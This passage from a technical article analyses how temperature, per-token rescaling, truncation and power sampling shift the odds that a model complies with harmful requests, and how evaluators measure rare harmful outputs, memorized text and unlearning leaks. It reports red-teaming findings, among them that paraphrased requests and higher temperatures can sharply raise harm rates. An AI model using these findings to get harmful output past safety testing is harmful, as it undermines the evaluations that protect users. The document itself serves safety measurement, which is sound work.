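The sign of $1 - a$ determines how a meaning's spread across wordings affects its probability. At $T = 1$, $1 - a$ is zero, so every meaning keeps its original probability. Below $T = 1$, it is negative, and a meaning with many effective wordings loses probability relative to one that was equally likely at $T = 1$ but has few. Above $T = 1$, the meaning with many wordings gains. The other factor, $P(M \mid x)^a$, widens the differences between likely and unlikely meanings at low temperatures and narrows them at high ones.

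In the running example, refusal has ten equally likely strings and harmful compliance has a million. The odds of compliance against refusal become

$$\left(\frac{1}{999}\right)^{a} \times 100{,}000^{\,1-a}$$

The table compares the resulting harm probability with the one we would get by applying temperature directly to the two meaning probabilities, 0.999 and 0.001, as if each meaning had a single wording.

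| Temperature | Applied to strings | Applied to meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 91% | 3.1% |

At $T = 0.5$, the spread of probability over many wordings by itself makes harmful compliance 100,000 times less likely. Harmful compliance becomes as likely as not at a temperature of about 1.6, and at $T = 2$ the spread turns it from an unlikely outcome into the usual one.

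As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely string approaches 1, even if its meaning had a low total probability. In the example, that string is a refusal. As the temperature grows without limit, all strings approach the same probability, so a meaning's probability approaches the fraction of strings that express it. For harmful compliance in the example, that fraction is 99.999%. This second limit requires a cap on output length, because otherwise there are infinitely many strings. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that without a cap, the sum over strings may be infinite even at a temperature modestly above 1.

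A real model can also produce nonsense, which has far more strings than any useful meaning. Suppose we add $10^{30}$ nonsensical strings with a probability of $10^{-40}$ each, or one in ten billion in total. At $T = 1.25$ they account for 0.6% of the probability, and harmful compliance stays at 3.8%. At $T = 2$ they account for almost all of it, and harmful compliance falls to about one in 300 million. So the probability of a harmful meaning with many wordings can rise with temperature and then fall again as the output stops making sense.

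A lower temperature isn't always safer either. In the earlier example, one meaning has four strings with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has 600 strings at 0.001 each. Lowering the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ raises the probability of the four-string meaning from 40% to 98.5%. If those four strings all recommend the same dangerous dose of a medicine, and the 600 all advise the user to see a doctor, the model gives the dangerous answer much more often at the lower temperature.

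### Rescaling one token at a time

Whole-sequence temperature is impractical to apply exactly because its formula sums over every possible string. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that in practice language models instead use token temperature, the per-token setting described earlier. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that the two give the same result.

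Suppose a model's reply to a dangerous request can open with any of five tokens. One has a probability of 0.6 and always leads to the same refusal. The other four, perhaps "Sure", "Certainly", "Here" and "Okay", have a probability of 0.1 each, and each leads to 1,000 equally likely continuations, all of which comply. The first two rows of the table give the probability of compliance. The last row shows the effect of token temperature if a single opening token had the whole 0.4.

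| | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token temperature | 10% | 40% | 62% |
| Whole-sequence temperature | 0.011% | 40% | 98% |
| Token temperature, one complying opener | 31% | 40% | 45% |

The two kinds of temperature differ in when they add up the continuations. Let $v$ be a first token and $r$ a continuation. Karan and Du show that the weight of $v$ is

$$\text{whole-sequence: } \sum_r P(v, r \mid x)^a \qquad\qquad \text{token: } \Big(\sum_r P(v, r \mid x)\Big)^a$$

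Whole-sequence temperature raises each string's probability to a power before adding, so the 4,000 complying strings count as 4,000 separate small probabilities. Token temperature first adds the probabilities of strings that share an opener, so only the four openers count separately. The Rényi entropy formula covers both cases if we apply it to the right distribution. For whole strings, compliance has 4,000 effective wordings, and its weight at $T = 0.5$ is $0.4^2/4000$. For first tokens, it has four, and its weight is $0.4^2/4$. Refusal has a weight of $0.6^2$ in both cases.

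Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact gap for any two candidate tokens. If $H_a(v)$ is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after $v$, then

$$\frac{\text{odds of } v \text{ against } u \text{ under whole-sequence temperature}}{\text{odds of } v \text{ against } u \text{ under token temperature}} = e^{(1-a)\,(H_a(v) - H_a(u))}$$

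They state this for temperatures below 1, but the algebra is the same above 1. In the example, a complying opening token has 1,000 effective continuations and the refusing token has one, so at $T = 0.5$ the odds under the two kinds of temperature differ by a factor of 1,000. If the refusing token also led to 1,000 equally likely refusals, the two entropies would be equal, and both kinds of temperature would give a 10% probability of complying at $T = 0.5$ and 62% at $T = 2$.

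Token temperature can also favour a meaning because its wordings begin alike. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) imagine a model that picks one of three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", with a probability of 0.3 each, and gives an irrelevant answer the rest of the time. A user might lower the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant answers. But "tap" is a more likely first token than "close", because two of the actions start with it, so as the token temperature approaches zero, the probability of "close door" does too. Lowering the whole-sequence temperature towards zero would instead bring the probability of each action to one third.

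So under token temperature, what matters is the branching at the tokens that decide the meaning. To make this precise, let $C_T(s)$ be the probability that a reply which has so far reached the text $s$ will end up complying. Then

$$C_T(s) = \sum_v P_T(v \mid s)\, C_T(sv)$$

If $C_T(sv)$ is the same for every possible next token $v$, rescaling the probabilities $P_T(v \mid s)$ does not change $C_T(s)$, because they still add up to one. Once a reply is certain to comply, the number of ways to finish it therefore has no effect on the probability of compliance. Similarly, a choice between synonyms in the middle of a reply matters only if it affects how likely the reply is to change course later.

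A reply may have several deciding tokens. For example, a model might reach harmful compliance only by passing three points, with a 10% chance of continuing at each, for a total probability of 0.1%. At a token temperature of 2, each chance rises to 25% and the total to 1.6%. If a single token with a 0.1% chance had decided the outcome, the total would have risen to 3.1%. The same change of temperature can therefore have different effects on two requests with the same harm probability at $T = 1$.

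Most replies probably contain few deciding tokens, though the evidence is indirect. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports that sharpening whole sequences changes the model's behaviour mainly at a sparse set of tokens where the model is uncertain. Not all of those tokens decide the meaning, since a model can also be uncertain between synonyms such as "begin" and "start".

Raising the token temperature can even make the output as a whole less random. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a model that writes only two tokens. In their example, the first token is A with probability 0.49 or B with probability 0.51. The second token is 99% predictable after A, but split 51% to 49% after B. From the formula, the entropy of the two-token output is about 1.08 at $T = 0.1$ and about 1.05 at $T = 0.5$. It falls because the higher temperature makes A more likely as the first token,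 and the second token is then almost certain.

The drop is small in that example but can be larger. If B led to 1,000 equally likely continuations and A to only one, the entropy would fall from 4.8 at $T = 0.1$ to 4.2 at $T = 1$. Raising whole-sequence temperature never lowers the entropy, because it always makes the distribution over strings more even. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often the reversal happens in real models.

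More randomness in tokens doesn't always mean more variety in meaning either. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let copies of a model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds and used a sentence encoder to measure how far the conversation moved in meaning. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the number of different words grew 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, but their measure of semantic variety within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. This is probably because much of the text at a temperature of 2 was close to nonsense, and the encoder represents different stretches of nonsense similarly. If so, the result fits the calculation above in which nonsense takes over, and does not show that moderate temperatures reduce variety.

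### Power sampling

Researchers have recently found ways to approximate whole-sequence temperature below 1. They call it power sampling, after the power $\alpha = 1/T$, and use it to improve a model's reasoning without further training. A common choice is $\alpha = 4$, or $T = 0.25$.

Karan and Du's method starts from a draft, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after that point. It then compares the string probabilities of the two versions, allowing for how likely the model was to propose each. It keeps the new version if it does better on this comparison, and sometimes even if it does worse. With enough repetitions, the results follow the whole-sequence distribution.

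Two later methods avoid most of the rewriting. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove that power sampling equals token temperature with an extra factor for each candidate token. The factor depends on how probability is spread over the continuations that follow the token, and they estimate it by sampling some of those continuations. Nothing follows the last token, so there the two kinds of temperature are the same.

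Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, instead write several candidates side by side at a token temperature of $1/\alpha$ and multiply each candidate's weight at every step by

$$\sum_v P(v \mid \text{text so far})^\alpha$$

These methods multiply each candidate's weight by a factor that is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one next token and smaller when it spreads the probability over several, so a candidate loses weight wherever the text could continue in several ways. From time to time, the methods drop candidates with low weights and copy those with high ones.

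Suppose a model gives "begin" and "start" a probability of 0.5 each. At $\alpha = 4$, having two wordings instead of one multiplies the meaning's weight by $2 \times 0.5^4 = 1/8$. Ten such choices multiply it by $8^{-10}$, or about one in a billion, although none of them affects the meaning. A stock phrase with only one wording loses no weight. Long replies usually contain more of these choices than short ones, so power sampling should tend to favour short and formulaic text, other things being equal.

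The method still worked well in Azizi and colleagues' tests. On the MATH500 set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% at a temperature of 1 and 62.8% at a token temperature of 0.25. It solved 70.6% with Karan and Du's sampler, which took 28 times as long as ordinary sampling, and 71.5% with the faster method. The more probable solutions were apparently often the correct ones, but Zenn and Geiping found that methods producing more probable strings did not reliably improve accuracy.

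Power sampling works less well when the right answer can be reached in many ways. For example, suppose a model can produce three solutions that reach the right answer, each with a probability of 20%, and one that reaches a wrong answer, with a probability of 40%. The right answer has a total probability of 60%, but power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ lowers it to 16% because each correct solution is less likely than the wrong one.

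Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) tested for this effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight solutions to each problem, then compared choosing the answer by an equal vote with choosing it by a vote weighted to imitate power sampling at $\alpha = 4$. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test set. In the worst case, a small Nemotron model on contest maths, weighting lowered the score from 34.1% to 15.7%.

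In one combination they examined closely, the average probability of a correct solution rose from 0.433 to 0.464. But the average lead of the right answer over the strongest wrong one fell from 0.132 to −0.072, because the leading wrong answers gained even more. With only eight long solutions to weigh, the most probable one probably decided most of the votes. The experiment therefore shows the danger of trusting single likely strings more clearly than it measures the effect of exact power sampling.

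An obvious remedy is to sharpen the probability of the answer after adding up the ways of reaching it. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, do this for models that write out their reasoning before a final answer. If $m(A \mid x)$ is the total probability of answer $A$ over all reasoning, their target is

$$P_\alpha(A \mid x) \propto m(A \mid x)^\alpha$$

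This removes the Rényi factor for the reasoning and leaves only the power of the total, as in the right-hand column of the first table. The algorithm samples several pieces of reasoning and then generates one answer, giving more weight to tokens that are likely after all of them.

Qwen3-1.7B solved 80.6% of MATH-500 problems with ordinary sampling, 76.2% with power sampling and about 90% with the new method. A simple majority vote over 32 samples did slightly better, at 92.0%. Majority voting is harder on the programming problems of HumanEval+ because the answers are whole programs. There, Qwen3-4B solved 84.3% with ordinary sampling, 89.0% with power sampling and about 92% with the new method.

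The method still treats answers as exact strings. Two programs that differ only in their variable names count as two competing answers, although the paper presents the method as suited to solutions with many surface forms. To sharpen a meaning fully, the method would also need a collapsing function that treats the two programs as equivalent.

Neither kind of sharpening distinguishes harmful meanings from harmless ones. In the running example, power sampling at $\alpha = 4$ would reduce harmful compliance to about one in $10^{27}$, but only because refusals are more likely and have fewer wordings. If the harmful reply were a well-known text that the model had memorized, and the safe replies varied, power sampling could make the harmful reply more common.

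### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before each draw. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) defines top-k sampling as keeping the $k$ most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods remove a meaning's wordings individually, regardless of their combined probability.

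Suppose a refusing first token has a probability of 0.6 and forty complying first tokens have 0.01 each. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps the refusing token and thirty of the complying ones, so the probability of compliance falls from 40% to $0.30/0.90$, or 33%. Top-k sampling with $k = 10$ keeps only nine complying tokens, so the probability falls to $0.09/0.69$, or 13%. If a single complying token had the whole 0.4, neither method would remove it. The effect reverses if one complying token has 0.6 and forty refusing tokens have 0.01 each, and the probability of compliance then rises from 60% to 67% with top-p and 87% with top-k.

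Cuts after the deciding token have no such effect. In the example with four complying openers, suppose the next token determines which of the 1,000 continuations follows. With $k = 10$, all five openers survive, and then ten continuations survive after each complying one. Rescaling makes each surviving continuation a hundred times as likely, so compliance stays at 40%, though with far fewer wordings. If we instead removed the same strings and rescaled once at the end, refusal would keep its weight of 0.6 and compliance would keep only 0.004, so the probability of compliance would be 0.7%.

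*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these two ways of rescaling. It proves that the distributions can drift further apart as the output gets longer, and shows that rescaling at every token can reverse which of two strings is more probable. The paper also tests both methods on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Rescaling once at the end usually produced text that was less like human writing, and the text was also shorter and more repetitive. This gives developers a second reason, besides saving computation, to keep rescaling token by token.

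Truncation makes reported temperatures harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues, for example, sampled their original solutions at a temperature of 1 but kept only the fifty most likely tokens at each step. With such a cutoff, a harm rate measured at "temperature 1" can omit meanings whose wordings begin with many different rare tokens, no matter how many samples are drawn.

### Whether temperature 1 makes multiplicity harmless

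Sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation produces each meaning with exactly its meaning probability. Under these settings, multiplicity adds no danger beyond what the harm probability already includes, and a tester who draws enough samples can estimate that probability directly, without counting wordings or estimating an entropy.

But the estimate doesn't carry over to other settings. Consider two models that each start a refusal with one particular token, which has probability 0.999, and otherwise comply. One model has a single complying first token with probability 0.001, and the other has a hundred with probability 0.00001 each. Assume the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. The table gives each model's harm probability under token temperature or truncation.

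| Setting | One complying opener | A hundred complying openers |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| $T = 1$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $T = 2$ | 3.1% | 24% |
| $T = 1$, top-k of 50 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| $T = 1$, top-p of 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who counts harmful replies at $T = 1$ cannot tell these two models apart. Checking the first token of each harmful reply would help, since it is always the same in one model and varies widely in the other. Testing at the settings users will have is more reliable. Shih and colleagues note that many developers let users choose the temperature, and in those cases one test at $T = 1$ covers only one of the rows.

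## Measuring the probability of harmful output

Testers can check the greedy answer or compute the probability of one harmful string chosen in advance, both of which take less compute than estimating the total probability of harmful output. Either method can make a dangerous request look safe.

### One answer or one string

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so it can only sort requests into safe and unsafe. Suppose the first token determines whether a model complies, and there is one refusing token with a probability of 0.3 and seven complying tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. The greedy answer is a refusal, yet 70% of sampled replies are harmful.

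Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) gave an early demonstration in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They questioned a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, which is known as unlearning. The greedy answers suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but some sampled answers contained the right keyword. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. This limit is also high when there are few samples, so fewer questions may actually leak that often. They also sampled 1,024 replies to a harmful request from each of three small models. For every model, the sampled replies were more toxic on average than the greedy answer.

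Computing the probability of a chosen string takes only one pass through the model, so this method is useful for testing many requests. But that probability is only one term of the sum, and in the running example each harmful string has just a millionth of the harm probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut for most of its experiments on the misuse of Anthropic's Claude models, and points out that it misses other wordings of the same content. If the chosen string is a sentence on how to make a toxic gas, the same sentence with the ingredients in the opposite order does not count.

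### How many samples a rare event needs

The direct method is to sample $n$ replies and take the share that are harmful. If the harm probability is $p$, the chance that all $n$ replies are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about $3/p$. For $p = 0.01$ it is about 300 samples, the example that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. But one harmful reply only proves that $p$ is not zero. The standard error of the estimated share, as a fraction of $p$, is

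$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

so an error of 10% takes about $100/p$ samples.

| Harm probability | Samples for a 95% chance of one harmful reply | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 100 million |

These figures are for a single request. The last row matters in practice because popular chatbots have so many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, something that happens once in a million replies would happen about 2,500 times a day.

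A test that finds no harmful replies is also limited evidence that harm is rare. If all 1,024 sampled replies are harmless, the 95% upper limit on the harm probability is still 0.29%. When $p$ is far below $1/n$, the share of harmful samples is nearly always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this share then cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

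### Ten thousand replies to the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, shows how much a greedy test can miss. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They added no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1 from each of five open models, for a total of more than 15 million sampled answers. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

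| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request, it had given them to more.

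The right-hand column does not give harm probabilities. A request with harm probability $p$ produces at least one harmful answer in 10,000 with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

This is 63% for $p = 0.0001$ and over 99.99% for $p = 0.001$, so a request that draws a harmful answer once in a thousand tries counts the same as one that draws a harmful answer half the time. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with an average harm rate anywhere from 0.0074%, if each of those requests drew a single harmful answer, to 74%, if every answer to them was harmful. The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, since wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself put 63% of requests in it. Olmo-3-7B's much lower figure suggests that the judge makes such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

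The five models are small and answered without reasoning first, and each conversation contained a single request, so the percentages may not carry over to the larger models behind current chatbots. The experiment does show that a model can refuse under greedy decoding and still have a harm probability high enough to matter.

The gap between the columns shows that harmful answers can have some probability even when greedy decoding doesn't produce them, but the experiment doesn't show that the gap comes from the many ways of wording a harmful answer. Suppose two models refuse under greedy decoding and each has a harm probability of 0.001. One has a single harmful string with all of that probability, and the other has a million harmful strings with a billionth each. Both would almost certainly produce a harmful answer within 10,000 samples.

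Within-meaning entropy would distinguish the two models, and testers could estimate it from the harmful answers they have already collected. The estimate is the logarithm of the estimated harm probability minus the average log-probability of those answers, which anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute.

The running example also assumes that refusals have far fewer wordings than harmful answers. This is plausible because many refusals are short and formulaic, but no published study seems to have compared the within-meaning entropy of the two. The closest evidence is about the reasons models give for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals. These percentages don't measure entropy, because a model can word the same reason in thousands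 of ways. A fair comparison would also have to account for length, since a long answer has more places where the wording can vary.

### Sampling from a different model

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a different model, the proposal model $q$, which gives harmful replies more often. Each harmful reply then gets a weight that corrects for how much the proposal model overproduces it:

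$$P(M \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)\right]$$

Here $h(y)$ is 1 if $y$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. If we write the average as a sum over strings, $q(y \mid x)$ cancels and leaves the sum of $P(y \mid x)$ over the harmful strings. The tester therefore doesn't need a list of wordings and can instead compute the probability of each sampled string under both models.

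Suppose the true harm probability is 0.001, and the proposal model produces harmful replies half the time, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every harmful reply then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. Half of the samples contribute this weight and the rest contribute zero, so the average is 0.001. With 500 samples, the standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 samples to be as precise.

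Real savings are smaller because a proposal model does not word its harmful replies as the original model would. Suppose half of the original model's harm probability comes from replies that the proposal model produces only once in 10,000 samples. A run of 500 samples will miss all of them 95% of the time and give an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true value. If one of them appears, its weight is $0.0005/0.0001 = 5$, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0105, roughly ten times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but a single run can be badly wrong. Multiplicity therefore affects this method, because more varied harmful replies are harder for the proposal model to cover.

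Angell and colleagues searched for a proposal model that kept this error small. Their estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with the share of harmful replies among 10,000 plain samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They could estimate harm probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, and the advantage over plain sampling was greater for the rarer behaviour. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

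Some of the estimates are far too low to check by sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated harm probability is $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Even the brute-force estimates are imprecise at the low end. An estimate of 0.001 from 10,000 samples is based on only ten harmful replies and has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. An estimate in the trillionths may mean that the request is very safe, or that the proposal model missed important harmful replies.

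Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, takes every token from the original model, without a proposal model, but generates more continuations of partial replies that look likely to turn harmful. Suppose there are 100 partial replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look suspicious based on signals inside the model. The method then continues 50 copies of the suspicious replies, which share their total weight of 0.02, and 50 of the others, which share 0.98. If five of the suspicious copies become harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$. The method repeats this reweighting at several points in the reply.

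Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased even if the signals are useless, though useless signals don't reduce the number of samples needed. If the tester later changes the definition of harm, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate. A proposal model built for one definition, by contrast, may rarely produce outputs that are harmful under another.

Several of these methods come from physics and chemistry, where researchers have long had to estimate the probability of rare events. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, draw on that work to sample whole completions from a series of distributions that increasingly favour the rare property, then combine the samples with suitable weights. They tested the method on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often a story would be very hard to read. The method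 applies to any property that a program can score, but it has not yet been tested on harm.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that recombines a model's internal activations. They fed random inputs to very small models and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The recombination method splits the activations into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. Assuming that the two parts vary independently, it gets about 4.3 billion artificial runs from 65,536 real ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find actual inputs that trigger the behaviour, while recombination could in principle work where nobody can find any. Because the target was a single token, Wu and Hilton did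 not have to account for different wordings with the same meaning.

### A set of strings with exact borders

Memorized text lets researchers measure the effect of extra wordings without a judge. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can violate privacy or copyright, and a copy with a changed comma is almost as much of a problem as an exact one. Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens of a passage and looked at the probability of the next 50. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the original. This rule is a collapsing function that a program can apply without error.

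For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gave the exact continuation a probability of 0.1431, about one in seven. A greedy test for exact copies would have missed this passage, because the greedy continuation differed slightly from the book. Including two near-verbatim variants, one of them the greedy continuation, raised the total probability to 0.3579, and a wider search raised it to at least 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

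There are too many variants to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{12}$ ways to replace up to two of the 50 tokens, and most of the resulting variants have almost no probability. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search to look for the most probable variants. At each step, the search extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it keeps all 800 candidates. Adding the exact probabilities of the near-verbatim candidates gives a lower bound on the total probability. This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 ordinary samples. For a passage with a total of around 0.01, the bound was 89.4% of an estimate from 10,000 samples.

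The search works because memorized text concentrates its probability on few strings. If a 50-token string has a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 0.87. The string can depart from the most likely token at most nine times, since any other token has a probability of at most 0.5 and $0.5^{10}$ is already below 0.001. The search therefore rarely drops such a string. Harmful advice can be worded freely, so its probability may be spread over many more strings. In the running example, 800 of the million harmful strings would have a total probability of 0.0000008, less than a thousandth of the true harm probability.

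The experiments also separate the effect of greedy decoding from that of wording. The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that Olmo 2 32B reproduced under four tests.

| | Exact text only | Near-verbatim text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Comparing the top row with the bottom row shows what greedy decoding misses, and comparing the left column with the right shows what a test for one string misses. Both omissions matter here. Even when the test accounts for sampling, counting near-verbatim text raises the share from 1.42% to 2.57%, and the search may have missed more cases. The rates stayed near zero on passages written after the model's training data ended, so chance matches do not explain the result.

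Including near-verbatim text can greatly increase the probability measured for an individual passage. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the 0.001 threshold only when near-verbatim text was included, and in 1,289 of them the exact text had a probability of zero. Zeros are possible because Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with $k = 40$. One passage had a near-verbatim total of 0.777, and a typical difference from the book was a space after a dash.

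That case also shows why a low share for the exact text doesn't prove that there are many wordings, since nearly all of the probability could belong to a single variant with different spacing. The exact text had a median of 27.5% of the near-verbatim probability for Llama 2 7B on *Gatsby*, and 0.03% for Olmo 2 7B on Wikipedia. Within-meaning entropy would measure how evenly the variants share the rest.

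### Models trained to forget

Unlearning has a similar problem, since a model has not forgotten a fact if it still states it in other words. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score each of $k$ sampled answers for how much it reveals and take the expected value of the highest score. If the score is simply yes or no, leak@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers reveals the fact. They estimate it by drawing a larger number of answers, $n$, and counting the $c$ answers that leak:

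$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no leak. For example, two leaks in 200 answers give a leak@128 of 0.87.

The main results come from TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. A small Llama model first learned the answers, and various unlearning methods were then used to try to remove them. Another model checked whether each sampled answer implied the correct one.

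| Model | One answer | At least one of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After unlearning with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |

NPO and BLUR-NPO are two established unlearning methods. NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 is a less serious failure than it appears, because a model that had never seen the facts scored 0.622. Some of that model's hits are presumably lucky guesses, since a question about an author's field has a limited number of likely answers, and others may be mistakes by the checking model. NPO scored modestly above this control, and BLUR-NPO did not. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to make models forget, but this test does not support so strong a claim.

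Some questions produce leaks often and others hardly ever. If every question had a 0.206 chance of a leak per answer, 128 answers would reveal practically every fact, but the actual figure is 0.745.

A leak does not need many wordings either. In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, greedy decoding never picked the first token of the sensitive answer, but once sampling had picked it, the model completed the answer with high confidence, so the fact leaked through a single unlikely branch. This fits another of their results on TOFU. When top-p was 0.2, leaks hardly increased with more samples, even at a temperature of 1, because such a strict cutoff removes most unlikely branches.

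### From one request to a whole deployment

Most of these estimates take the prompt as fixed, but users word the same request in different ways, and the harm probability for one wording is a poor guide to the request in general. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and the harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in eight million for a question about the "best way" to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 0.28 for a paraphrase that asked for the "leading method". With 100 plain samples per request, this model gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst paraphrase.

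If $D(x)$ is the probability that a user sends prompt $x$, the harm rate for a whole deployment is

$$\sum_x D(x)\,P(M \mid x)$$

A few very dangerous prompts can contribute most of this sum, and a small test set may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than they test. Let $Q(n)$ be the harm probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their forecast assumes that

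$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-r}$$

where they fit $C$ and $r$ to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set. Suppose the left side is 12 for $n = 100$ and 9 for $n = 1{,}000$. It shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so it should be about 5.1 for $n = 100{,}000$. In terms of probabilities, the worst prompt in a hundred has a harm probability of about 0.000006, and the worst in a hundred thousand is predicted to have one of about 0.006.

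They tested this on prompts that asked for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the chosen string among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts.

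Those forecasts concern one string per substance, so Jones and colleagues repeated the test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any reply that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging, but the test left less room for large errors because they drew 100 replies to most prompts and 500 to some, too few to measure probabilities much below 0.01 and 0.002 respectively.

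Small risks also add up when no single prompt is very dangerous. If the $i$-th prompt has harm probability $p_i$ and each prompt gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

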